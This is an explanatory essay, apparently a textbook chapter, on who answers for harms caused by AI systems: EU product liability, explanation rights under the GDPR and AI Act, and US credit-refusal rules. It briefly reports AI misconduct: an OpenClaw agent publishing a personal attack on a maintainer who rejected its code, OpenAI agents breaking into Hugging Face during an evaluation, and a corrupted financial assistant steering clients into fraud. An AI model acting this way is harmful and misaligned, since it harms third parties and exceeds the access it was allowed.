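Even a complete account of how a harm happened leaves open who should answer for it. Answering for a harm can mean deserving blame or having to pay, and one often applies without the other. For example, an employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake without having done anything wrong. In court, the result also depends on who has the burden of proof. If Ana has to show that the vendor was careless and can't get the evidence, she loses even if the vendor was careless.

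### Control and foresight

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. The person must have had some control over what happened, and she must have known, or been able to find out, what her conduct could lead to. A driver who has his first seizure at the wheel meets neither condition, but he would meet both if his doctor had told him to stop driving, because he could have left the car at home.

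People involved with an AI system often meet only one of the two conditions. The vendor's engineers controlled how the scoring model learned, but they had never heard of Ana. The clerk had Ana's file open, but the bank may not have let her overrule the score. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) calls a position like the clerk's "nominal responsibility", which means being formally in charge of a decision without the authority to change it. The people who could have prevented the mistake work elsewhere, but the clerk is easy to blame because her name is on the letter.

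### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Nguyen and colleagues start from four barriers to accountability for computer systems that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996. The best known is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a system that nobody can single out one of them as answerable for the result. The others are the habit of treating bugs as nobody's fault, the temptation to blame a convenient target, and firms' practice of claiming the benefits of owning software while disclaiming liability for it.

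The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a different difficulty in 2004. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer determines how it behaves, and an operator who follows the instructions knows what to expect. A machine that learns can behave in ways neither could have predicted. Matthias concluded that neither can then fairly be held responsible. Society must therefore, he argued, either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap".

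The problem of many hands can hide responsibility that exists. If the vendor's data team knew that postcodes stand in for ethnic origin, and its sales team knew that the bank would use the model for home loans, the vendor as a whole knew enough to act. By contrast, Matthias's responsibility gap would remain even if everyone pooled what they knew.

Much of what people call a responsibility gap is bad organisation. A bank can name one person who answers for its scoring system and give her the power to switch it off. Nguyen and colleagues accept that clear duties and better tracking can fix diffusion of responsibility inside a firm. The problem is harder to fix between firms because each can blame the other, but contracts and laws can settle in advance who pays.

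### Predictable kinds of failure

Matthias had in mind cases where a well-run firm is surprised by its own product, so poor organisation doesn't explain them. The usual reply is that a firm can foresee a kind of failure without foreseeing the particular output. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) illustrates this with a die. Suppose a manufacturer sells a fair six-sided die that does damage whenever the same number comes up five times in a row. The manufacturer can't know what any buyer will roll, but the last four rolls have to match the first, so the chance of damage in five rolls is (1/6)⁴, or 1 in 1,296. (Hilbert gives 0.01 per cent, which is the chance for one chosen number, but any of the six would do the damage.) If a million buyers roll five times each, the manufacturer should expect about 770 accidents.

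As a real example, Hilbert cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 per cent of the people who use its chatbot in a given week show signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million weekly users, that comes to 630,000 people. OpenAI can therefore hardly claim that it did not expect some of its users to be psychotic, though the estimate does not show that the chatbot made anyone ill.

Whether this reply works depends on how broadly one describes the kind of failure. Everyone can foresee that software sometimes goes wrong, and if that were enough, every developer would be to blame for every error. "The model will miss tumours on scans from machines not represented in its training data" is a more useful description, because a developer who thinks of it can test for it or warn hospitals. The reply closes the gap for failures that somebody could have anticipated at that level of detail, but leaves a smaller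 gap for failures that no reasonable test would have revealed.

### Layers of intention and accountability voids

Hilbert, whose article appeared in the journal *PNAS* on 30 October 2026, thinks that the law can find a responsible person in nearly every case. He argues that every machine-learning system starts from a goal that a human chose, and that further human choices follow at each later layer. For Ana's loan, the layers might look like this:

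| Layer | Choice | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Predict who will miss three payments within two years | The vendor |
| Training | Which past loans the model learns from | The vendor, then the bank |
| Deployment | The cut-off, and what the clerk sees | The bank |
| User interaction | What the clerk enters and confirms | The clerk |
| Continuing care | Whether to check estimates against later repayments | The bank |

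At each layer, an investigator then asks whether the choice is attributable to the party, whether the choice caused the harm and that kind of harm was foreseeable, and what share of the responsibility the party should bear. A party's responsibility grows with how specifically it intended the output and with what it knew or should have known.

This gives an investigator a good list of people who might be responsible, but an unbroken chain of human choices proves less than Hilbert suggests. The maker of a kitchen knife also chose every feature of it, and few people would hold the maker responsible for a stabbing. The main ways to distinguish careless people from those merely involved are to ask whether the harm was foreseeable and whether a safer design was available. Lawyers applied both tests long before machine learning.

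Nguyen and colleagues, who published in August 2026, doubt that effort is always enough. They argue that in some arrangements of people, systems and institutions, nobody can explain a decision, submit to judgment and face consequences. They call this "constitutive unaccountability" and derived 20 conditions for it from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. As a test, they examined OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model act on its user's behalf, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent wrote and published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains a programming library, after he rejected its code. For more than a week nobody could identify the person running the agent.

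That count is weak evidence about AI systems in general, since the researchers chose what they describe as the most autonomous agent on public record and relied on three public sources. The problem also looks fixable, because a rule that every agent must carry its operator's registered name would have given the volunteer someone to complain to on the first day.

The two positions are closer than they seem. Nguyen and colleagues place their conditions on a scale, and accountability is impossible under any arrangement only at the far end, where the AI system itself would be held to account. That fails because software cannot experience punishment or remorse. Hilbert would agree, as he wants to hold only people and companies responsible. Nguyen and colleagues recommend new rules and redesigned liability for the conditions in the middle of the scale. Hilbert likewise admits that existing law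 works poorly when several firms build one system and when a claimant has to prove fault inside an opaque model.

Hilbert thinks the problem persists mainly because institutions and precedents are lacking. Nguyen and colleagues add that some firms benefit from being hard to hold responsible and will resist changes that would make it easier. The evidence from earlier cases supports them, since a vendor that keeps its model secret makes Ana's claim harder to prove and loses nothing by doing so. One remedy they mention is to hold people liable regardless of fault, which removes the need to settle who deserves blame.

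### Proving fault and proving a defect

Suppose software for reading scans misses a patient's tumour. His doctor relies on the result, and the tumour has spread by the time another doctor finds it. Under fault liability, the patient must prove that the manufacturer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict product liability, he must instead prove that the product was defective.

| Step | Fault liability | Strict product liability | What opacity does |
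|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | Paul suffered a loss that the law protects | He suffered a type of damage on the statute's list | Very little, since his medical records show it |
| Wrong | The manufacturer was careless | The product was less safe than people may expect | Hides what the developers could have done differently, and whether one error reflects a wider weakness |
| Causation | The carelessness caused the damage | The defect caused the damage | Hides what a sound system would have reported |

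Paul's case is a good deal easier if he has to prove that the product was defective rather than that its developers were careless, because he needs evidence about the product and can ignore the developers' state of mind. To prove carelessness, he would need to know what the developers knew, which tests they skipped and what a competent developer would have done instead.

But a single mistake doesn't prove a defect. If the software finds 95 tumours in 100 and good doctors find 90, the public may be entitled to expect only that 95% rate, and Paul's tumour was one of the five in 100 that the software misses. His case is stronger if he can show that the software fails unusually often on scans like his. That evidence comes from comparing many patients, as it did with the American health-risk algorithm.

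### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

In 1985 the EU made manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It has now replaced those rules with the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). Under the directive, software is a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Information, such as the contents of an e-book, is not a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, a product's ability to keep learning after its release.

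The Directive's recitals are introductory paragraphs that guide how courts read its articles. One of them states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm, which is in effect a reply to Matthias. The Directive also addresses the problem of many hands by making everyone who is liable for the same damage liable for all of it. If the scan software contains a faulty component from another firm, Paul can claim the full amount from either manufacturer and leave the two firms to settle how to divide it.

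Article 9 covers disclosure of evidence. Paul first has to present enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible, such as a second doctor's opinion that the tumour was visible on the scan. The court can then order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees it. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. According to a recital, disclosure also includes documents the defendant has to create by compiling or sorting evidence it already has.

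Rerunning the software on Paul's scan with a corrected model might provide the most informative evidence. It is less clear that a court can order this, because creating new evidence goes further than compiling what exists. The Directive also leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so if Paul sues only the manufacturer, Article 9 does not cover the hospital's logs of what the doctor saw on her screen.

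Article 10 keeps the burden of proof on the claimant but eases it with rebuttable presumptions, which require a court to treat a fact as established unless the defendant disproves it.

| What Paul shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose evidence as ordered | A defect |
| The product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
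| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The rule on excessive difficulty matters most for opaque systems. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and describes a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. Paul has to offer arguments that proof is too difficult, and the manufacturer may contest them. He does not have to explain the system's particular characteristics or how they make proof harder.

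Paul still has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the Directive does not attach a number to "likely". Suppose disclosure reveals that the software misses 10 tumours in 100 on most scans but 30 in 100 on scans from the older machine used for Paul. Suppose also that a corrected version would miss only 10 in 100 on that machine and would find every tumour the present version finds. Then the fault accounts for 20 of every 30 misses on that machine, so there is a two-thirds chance that it explains why the software missed Paul's tumour. If early treatment stops the disease from spreading in 60 per cent of patients like him, the chance that the fault led to the spread is 2/3 × 0.6, or 40 per cent.

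A court that reads "likely" as "more likely than not" would accept that the fault caused the missed diagnosis but might not accept that it caused the spread. A different presumption helps Paul more. The error rates may be enough to establish the defect directly, and a late diagnosis is the typical result of software that overlooks tumours. The court should then presume the causal link, and the manufacturer has to rebut that presumption using the 40 per cent. Paul could therefore win or lose on the same figures, depending on who has to prove causation.

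Hilbert proposes a more generous presumption for American courts. Once a system has caused a foreseeable kind of harm, the company would have to show that it took adequate care and had no reasonable safer design. Under that rule, Paul would not have to show that a defect was likely, but the maker of an excellent scan reader would have to defend itself in court over each of the few tumours the product inevitably misses.

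### Defences and time limits

A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, or that the defect probably arose afterwards. It can't use the second defence if the defect came from software or updates under its control, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety. The doctor's negligence doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes Paul, and no contract can exclude liability towards him. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. Claims generally expire ten years after the product's release, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

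The development-risk defence makes foresight relevant again. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant. A manufacturer cannot rely on this defence merely because its model is opaque, since testing can reveal a fault that nobody can explain. In Paul's case, a simple comparison of error rates between scanning machines would have exposed the fault, so the defence should fail.

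States may restrict this defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering. States also differ on disclosure, according to an overview by another law firm, Covington (2025, last updated August 2026). The Danish draft expressly lets courts order a party to produce newly compiled documents. Finland's draft would let courts decide only how a party presents existing evidence, and they could not enforce the order with fines.

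The Directive also applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a cutoff that Reed Smith explains was moved by a day in a correction to the original text. The 1985 rules continue to govern older products. This cutoff is hard to apply to software that changes every month. Under the recitals, an update counts as a new release only if it substantially modifies the product. A patient injured in 2027 by software first sold in 2025 may therefore have to argue about whether a later update was substantial before the court considers the injury.

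### A missed tumour and a refused loan

Paul's injury is the kind of damage the Directive covers, if the manufacturer released the software after the cut-off date. The Directive covers only death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, other than the product itself and property used only for work; and the loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally.

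The Directive does not cover Ana's refusal. She lost a chance to buy a flat, which lawyers call pure economic loss because it did not follow from any injury to her or her property. A recital states that pure economic loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes the same limit for AI agents: a company that sells one under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses. The clients whom the corrupted financial assistant steered into a fraudulent product would have no claim under the Directive either.

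If the refusal had made Ana ill and a psychiatrist had certified it, the Directive would cover her damage, but she would still need to show a defect. The Directive defines defects by safety rather than fitness for use, and a court would probably not find a credit model unsafe just because it is poor at judging borrowers.

She can still sue under national law on contracts, negligence or discrimination, or seek compensation for a breach of data-protection law. The Directive doesn't affect those claims, so its presumptions and disclosure rules don't help her with them. The EU has therefore eased the burden of proof for people with bodily injuries, but not for many of the people scoring systems turn away.

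### Which countries have adopted the rules

An EU directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced that the German Bundestag would vote on its bill on 8 October, and a press release from that week, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), reports that the bill passed. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects the German rules to cover apps and AI systems from 9 December.

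That makes at least four countries, and others may have finished during the autumn. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. The delay matters because a private person generally cannot sue a company under a directive alone. Until Austria passes its law, an Austrian patient has to rely on the old rules, though courts should interpret them in line with the new Directive as far as the wording allows.

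### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's proven fault had caused an AI system's output. It could have helped people claim for losses that product liability leaves out, including some caused by discrimination. Ana would still have had to prove that the bank or the vendor was at fault. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the economy more competitive.

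The European Parliament argued about that decision on 22 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and wants the proposal back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, where everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. She wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, accused the Socialists and Greens of living on a different planet and argued that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules, parts of which do not yet apply. Earlier that month, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had also maintained that the AI Act is sufficient to deal with the risks of autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is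 Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

Van Sparrentak's point about testing supports her case better than her charger example does. Existing law already covers exploding chargers, and the revised Directive extends the same treatment to software that injures people. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face could not claim under the Directive, because it is a company and only natural persons can claim. OpenAI might also have argued that it had not yet put the model on the market.

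Kokalari's answer doesn't solve this problem, because the AI Act imposes duties and fines but gives an injured person no right to damages. A better argument for waiting is that no court has applied the revised Directive yet, so nobody knows how much of the gap national courts will close by themselves. That would justify a delay of a few years, but it wouldn't help Ana in the meantime.

### A chatbot case in the United States

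American claimants have no comparable statute, so they adapt older law. The leading example is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the lawsuit over the 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. It is one of dozens of cases that link chatbots to suicide or psychosis. The defence raised the question of whether a chatbot's output is speech, which the American constitution protects, or part of a product. This question hardly arises for an AI that reads scans. In a 2025 ruling, the judge treated the chatbot as a product and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that its output was speech. She also kept Google in the case because the claim alleged that the company had contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks.

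That ruling came before any trial, so the judge did not have to decide whether the chatbot caused the boy's death. Hilbert argues causation from the design. People at the company built a character that sustained an intimate relationship, offered it to vulnerable users and left out safeguards, though nobody there set out to encourage suicide. On this view, the claimant has to show that these choices made such a harm foreseeable and that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk, but she does not have to find the parameter behind a particular message.

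The model's opacity is then less of an obstacle than the uncertainty about what the boy would have done if the replies had been different. Experts could run the conversations through a version with better safeguards and see how the replies change, but they can't test how he would have acted after reading them. A company can point to other possible causes, and a claimant can answer that a contributing cause is enough. Jurors may accept a design argument of this sort. In the first social media case of this kind to reach a jury, the jurors awarded damages against Meta and Google, although that case concerned features such as beauty filters, not a chatbot.

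A European court would face a similar uncertainty. The revised Directive covers death and could spare the family from proving how the model worked, but they would still need to show that its defect likely caused the death. The company might also argue that the chatbot's words are information, which the Directive does not treat as a product. That argument seems weaker than it would be for an e-book, because the chatbot generates its words by running software, but no court has settled the question.

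### The doctor, the manufacturer and the explanation

Paul could also sue his doctor or the hospital, but he would normally have to prove fault. Whether the doctor was at fault depends partly on the information the software gave her. Writers on liability in healthcare have contrasted an AI "Oracle" with an "AI Colleague". Here, an Oracle means a scan reader that gives only a verdict, and a Colleague means one that also marks what it examined and gives reasons the doctor can question.

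If the Oracle reports "no tumour", the doctor can look at the scan herself, but she can't examine the Oracle's reasoning. If the product has a good record and she used it as instructed, Paul will find it hard to argue that she was careless, and his claim shifts towards the manufacturer. A court might still think it careless to rely on a verdict that nobody could check. With a Colleague, Paul's lawyer can more easily challenge her by asking why she didn't look at the lower part of the lung when the screen showed that the software had ignored it.

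A good explanation can therefore reduce harm to patients while increasing the doctor's exposure to lawsuits. Suppose the software misses ten tumours. The doctor catches four of them herself with the Oracle and seven with the Colleague. With the Colleague, three patients are diagnosed late instead of six, but each of the three can argue that the doctor had the warning in front of her. A doctor who worries about lawsuits might prefer the Oracle, although her patients would be safer with the Colleague.

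The manufacturer has the opposite incentive, because every explanation it displays lets it argue that the doctor should have noticed the mistake. The revised Directive limits how much this argument helps. Warnings do not make a defective product safe, and a doctor's negligence does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient, so Paul can still recover everything from the manufacturer if he proves a defect. The explanation then mainly affects what the manufacturer can reclaim from the doctor or the hospital under national law. It could also affect whether the product is defective, because the public may expect less of an aid for specialists than of a device that works alone.

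All this assumes that the explanation is faithful. Courts consider a product's presentation when they decide whether it is defective, so a misleading explanation could count against the manufacturer. But Paul would need someone with access to the model to show that the explanation was misleading.

The doctor's working conditions matter too. If a hospital gives her two minutes for each scan, then, much like Ana's clerk, she has the authority to disagree with the software but no time to find a reason to. A court should then look more closely at whoever set the schedule.

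## When an explanation should be required

Whether the law should require AI systems to explain their decisions depends on what people want the explanations for. They may want to detect harm, repair a system, assign responsibility, contest a decision, or make sense of what happened to them. A doctor who has two minutes for each scan gains little from software that explains its findings, so requiring explanations would do little for her patients.

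### Four practical purposes

Detecting harm seldom requires an explanation. Researchers found the fault in the American health-risk algorithm by comparing groups of patients, and a regulator can check a lender's decisions the same way. Explanations are useful mainly for suggesting where to look first.

An engineer who has to repair a system needs to know what causes its errors across many cases, rather than for one applicant. A vendor can study its own model without being legally required to. A bank that bought the model depends on the vendor for information, so it may need a law that requires the vendor to provide it. Some repairs need no explanation. If a model does badly with people who have just changed jobs, the bank can send their applications to an underwriter while the vendor looks for the reason.

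Even a faithful explanation is not enough to assign responsibility, because it shows what the system did but not what anyone knew about it beforehand. If the records that could show what people knew are missing, a court can rely on presumptions instead.

To contest a decision, Ana needs something specific enough to dispute. A copy of her data might be enough, since she would see that one debt appears twice. If the data are correct, she needs to know how the bank used them. Neither the data nor the explanation helps unless someone at the bank has the authority to change the result. The bank could instead have an underwriter who hasn't seen the score make a new decision, and then she wouldn't need an explanation. But that costs the bank more, and in the invented figures used earlier, the underwriter would grant the loan only three times in ten.

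### Hermeneutic harm

People want to understand what happened to them even when they can do nothing about it. *Hidden Risks* (Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann, 2025) uses "hermeneutic harm" for the emotional pain of long being unable to make sense of an event in one's life. The paper treats this as a secondary harm, which arises from trying to deal with an earlier one. If someone is mugged, the mugging is the primary harm and any lasting trauma is secondary.

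Rebera and colleagues base their account on psychology. People have general expectations about how things go and how others ought to treat them. When an event contradicts those expectations, they can reinterpret the event or revise the expectations. Ana might decide that her finances were weaker than she thought, or that banks are less fair than she believed. If she can do neither, the refusal continues to trouble her. Rebera and colleagues cite Babalwa Mhlauli, whose father was tortured and murdered under apartheid. She told South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, "We do want to forgive, but we don't know whom to forgive."

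A bank that refuses Ana a loan could harm her by being unable to explain why, even if its system isn't faulty and the refusal itself does her no harm. That is because the natural default for judging this harm is the same refusal with an explanation she could follow.

Rebera and colleagues argue from invented cases and claim only that AI systems can cause hermeneutic harm and that wider use raises the risk. They don't estimate how many people suffer it. The definition requires prolonged pain, and most people who are refused a phone contract probably forget about it within a week. Hermeneutic harm is therefore a weak reason to require an explanation for every automated decision, but a better one when the decision changes the course of someone's life.

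### Explanations that don't bring understanding

An explanation can also fail to relieve this harm. In one of the invented cases, a bank's AI system refuses a loan to a small business owner, and the bank emails her a "Decision Report", a huge data file that she doesn't know how to open. At a meeting, the bank's IT staff identify many of the inputs and some of the weightings, but can't tell her how any particular part of her application affected the result. The report is useless to her, although the bank can use it to check its own quality standards. Rebera and colleagues add that a bad explanation may make matters worse by showing someone how little of the decision she can understand.

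In a variant of the case, a bank manager goes through the owner's application with her, answers her objections and suggests other kinds of credit. The owner may then accept the refusal even if she disagrees with the bank's criteria. The content of the explanation helps, and software might be able to provide that, but it also helps that someone took the trouble to explain. Rebera and colleagues doubt that an AI system can fully meet this expectation, and they concede that requiring a person to explain each decision would remove a main reason for automating it. A duty to offer a conversation on request would be much less of a burden, because many applicants would never ask for one.

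Some people will fully understand why an AI system harmed them and still be unable to accept it. Rebera and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian on a crossing because braking would probably have caused a pile-up. The pedestrian may know exactly why the car hit him, but he never expected a machine to sacrifice his safety to prevent another accident, and more detail about the calculation won't help him accept it.

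A more awkward problem is that a false explanation can relieve distress. Rebera and colleagues accept that when a person is trying to make sense of an event, the truth of an account matters less than its coherence and its fit with what the person already believes. A kind letter that wrongly attributed the decision to Ana's income might ease her distress and also stop her from looking for the duplicated debt. If relieving distress were the law's only purpose, that letter would satisfy it. The requirement for accuracy therefore has to come from the other purposes, above all her interest in contesting the decision.

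### The refused phone contract

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, requires. Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order in court, arguing that because of its trade secrets it did not have to disclose more than it already had. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the court found that this did not enable her to understand her score.

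CK won her case but still did not get an explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the company had added nothing since the judgment. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked an expert what the company ought to provide. The expert listed the personal data the company had used, the formula, the value it had assigned to CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company should also supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information. The court had good reason to want a check, because the information CK had received showed a very good credit standing, whereas the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford €10 a month.

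The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, how much the GDPR requires. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judges ruled on 27 February that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles that it actually applied to her data, and cannot use the system's complexity as an excuse. According to the judges, the main purpose of the right is to let people contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

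That purpose also explains why the company need not disclose its algorithm. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would be neither concise nor intelligible, so sending one would not satisfy the duty. The small-business owner's data file would fail for the same reason. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

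A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had, as a general rule, denied access where it would compromise a business secret. The judges held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule.

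The judgment does less to ensure that the explanation is true. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must be able to verify it. The judges answered that she can check her data through her separate right to a copy of it. They also said the company must explain any difference between the good rating it told her about and the bad one that led to the refusal. They did not give her the list of other people's scores. An applicant is unlikely to notice if a company describes its procedure wrongly but consistently.

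The judgment also doesn't address the choice among many true counterfactual explanations, so a bank can pick the most convenient one. It partly limits this by requiring that the applicant be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. A bank that used Ana's postcode would have to reveal that, even if its counterfactual mentioned only her income. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the applicant must be able to understand how the company used the data, but the press release isn't binding.

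The ruling came more than five years after the Austrian judgment that CK was trying to enforce, and it left the Vienna court to decide what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose. Few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long, so a right that depends on individual complaints works best when one ruling changes how a company treats everyone.

### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act contains two further duties, owed to different people. The first, in Article 13, is owed to deployers. Providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that cover accuracy, known limits and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. This would help Ana's bank question its vendor, but it gives Ana nothing directly. Bordt and colleagues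 analysed a draft with similar wording and concluded that it required transparency about how a system works, rather than explanations in the computer scientist's sense, and that it did not specify what "interpret" means technically.

When a deployer bases a decision about someone on the output of certain high-risk systems, Article 86 lets that person ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right that CK used, Article 86 does not require a fully automated decision, so a bank cannot avoid it by having a clerk confirm the result. It applies only where EU law does not already give her the same right.

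Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers the systems listed in Annex III, such as those used for credit scoring and recruitment. Software that reads medical scans is usually high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is listed in Annex III, so a patient whose tumour it missed would normally have no right to an explanation under this article. That seems hard to justify if the aim is to help people understand decisions that change their lives, though the patient can still ask their doctor.

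According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the July 2026 amendment delays most of the duties in Chapter III, which contains Article 13, so Ana's bank probably cannot rely on that article until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and its starting date may not have changed. But it applies only to high-risk systems, so Ana probably cannot use it before that date either, and it may not apply to older systems at all.

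### Credit refusals in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. In 1976, legislators wanted lenders to tell refused applicants more than that they had failed to meet the lender's standards. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes their examples, which include a recent change of job and too much existing debt. A lender must now notify an applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them.

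The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers Regulation B. Its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons for a decision against an applicant and to name only factors that the scoring system scored. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or show that the factor makes sense. For example, it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The CFPB thinks more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

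The rules even allow a choice of comparison group. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who passed narrowly, or with the average among all applicants, and report the factors on which she fell furthest short. Suppose Ana gets 20 points for her debts and 15 for her time in her current job:

| Comparison group | Average for debts | Average for time in job | Ana's largest shortfall |
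|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who passed narrowly | 45 | 25 | Debts (25 points, against 10) |
| All applicants | 40 | 45 | Time in job (30 points, against 20) |

Both methods comply. If the model has two factors, she would probably hear about both, but if it has dozens and the letter lists four, the choice of group can determine which four she sees.

A reason can also be accurate and still hide discrimination. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a November warning from the Federal Reserve that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. A letter that named "rental history" might describe the scored factor correctly without showing that it worked against one ethnic group. Finding that out would require comparing many applicants.

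The CFPB issued two circulars applying these rules to algorithms. The first, from 2022, dealt with lenders whose models were too complex for them to identify the reasons for their decisions. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders not to rely on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms if the listed reasons were inaccurate. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said it would reduce its enforcement to what statutes require.

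The duty still applies, because the circulars only interpreted it. The regulations still forbid lenders from ticking the closest reason on a form when it isn't the factor they used, according to a copy on CustomsMobile checked on 24 August 2026. A lender with an opaque model must therefore still find the factors it actually used. It faces less risk of enforcement by the CFPB if it doesn't, but other federal agencies and the states also supervise lenders.

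Some states are adding their own duties. According to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026), from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado must disclose that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show a refused customer all the data the AI used, and give her a way to correct mistakes. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's rules also cover those two businesses.

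### What Ana could demand

Ana lives in the EU, so the American rules are only a comparison. Her best first step is to ask for a copy of her data, which the GDPR entitles her to whether or not a person took part in the decision. The copy should include the estimate of her risk as well as her debts. If a debt appears twice, she can have the bank correct it and then ask what the result would have been without the duplicate. On the figures used earlier, she would have received the loan.

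The bank might refuse to explain the score by arguing that a clerk made the decision. That defence looks weak if the clerk confirms every refusal. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's highest court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. If the right applies, Ana can also ask for a person to reconsider the refusal. The bank could not withhold the vendor's formula merely by calling it a trade secret, but she might never see it, because the authority could decide that a plain description was enough.

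| | What an applicant can demand | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Her data and their correction; for automated decisions, an explanation and human review | She can hardly check the explanation |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably no use before December 2027, and older systems may escape it |
| US federal rules | The principal reasons for the refusal | The lender need not say how or why a factor counted |
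| Colorado, from 2027 | Notice of AI use, all the data the AI used, and correction | Applies in one state |

If Ana's file contained an error, Colorado's rule would help her more than the federal rule, which a letter citing "amount of debt" could satisfy. Neither rule would show her whether the vendor had chosen a bad target, and the GDPR wouldn't either.

### Results instead of reasons

A hospital director might reply that explanations matter little if the system works. Doctors could see that aspirin relieved pain, and they prescribed it for decades before anyone discovered how it did so. On this view, the law should require evidence of good results and leave explanations to researchers.

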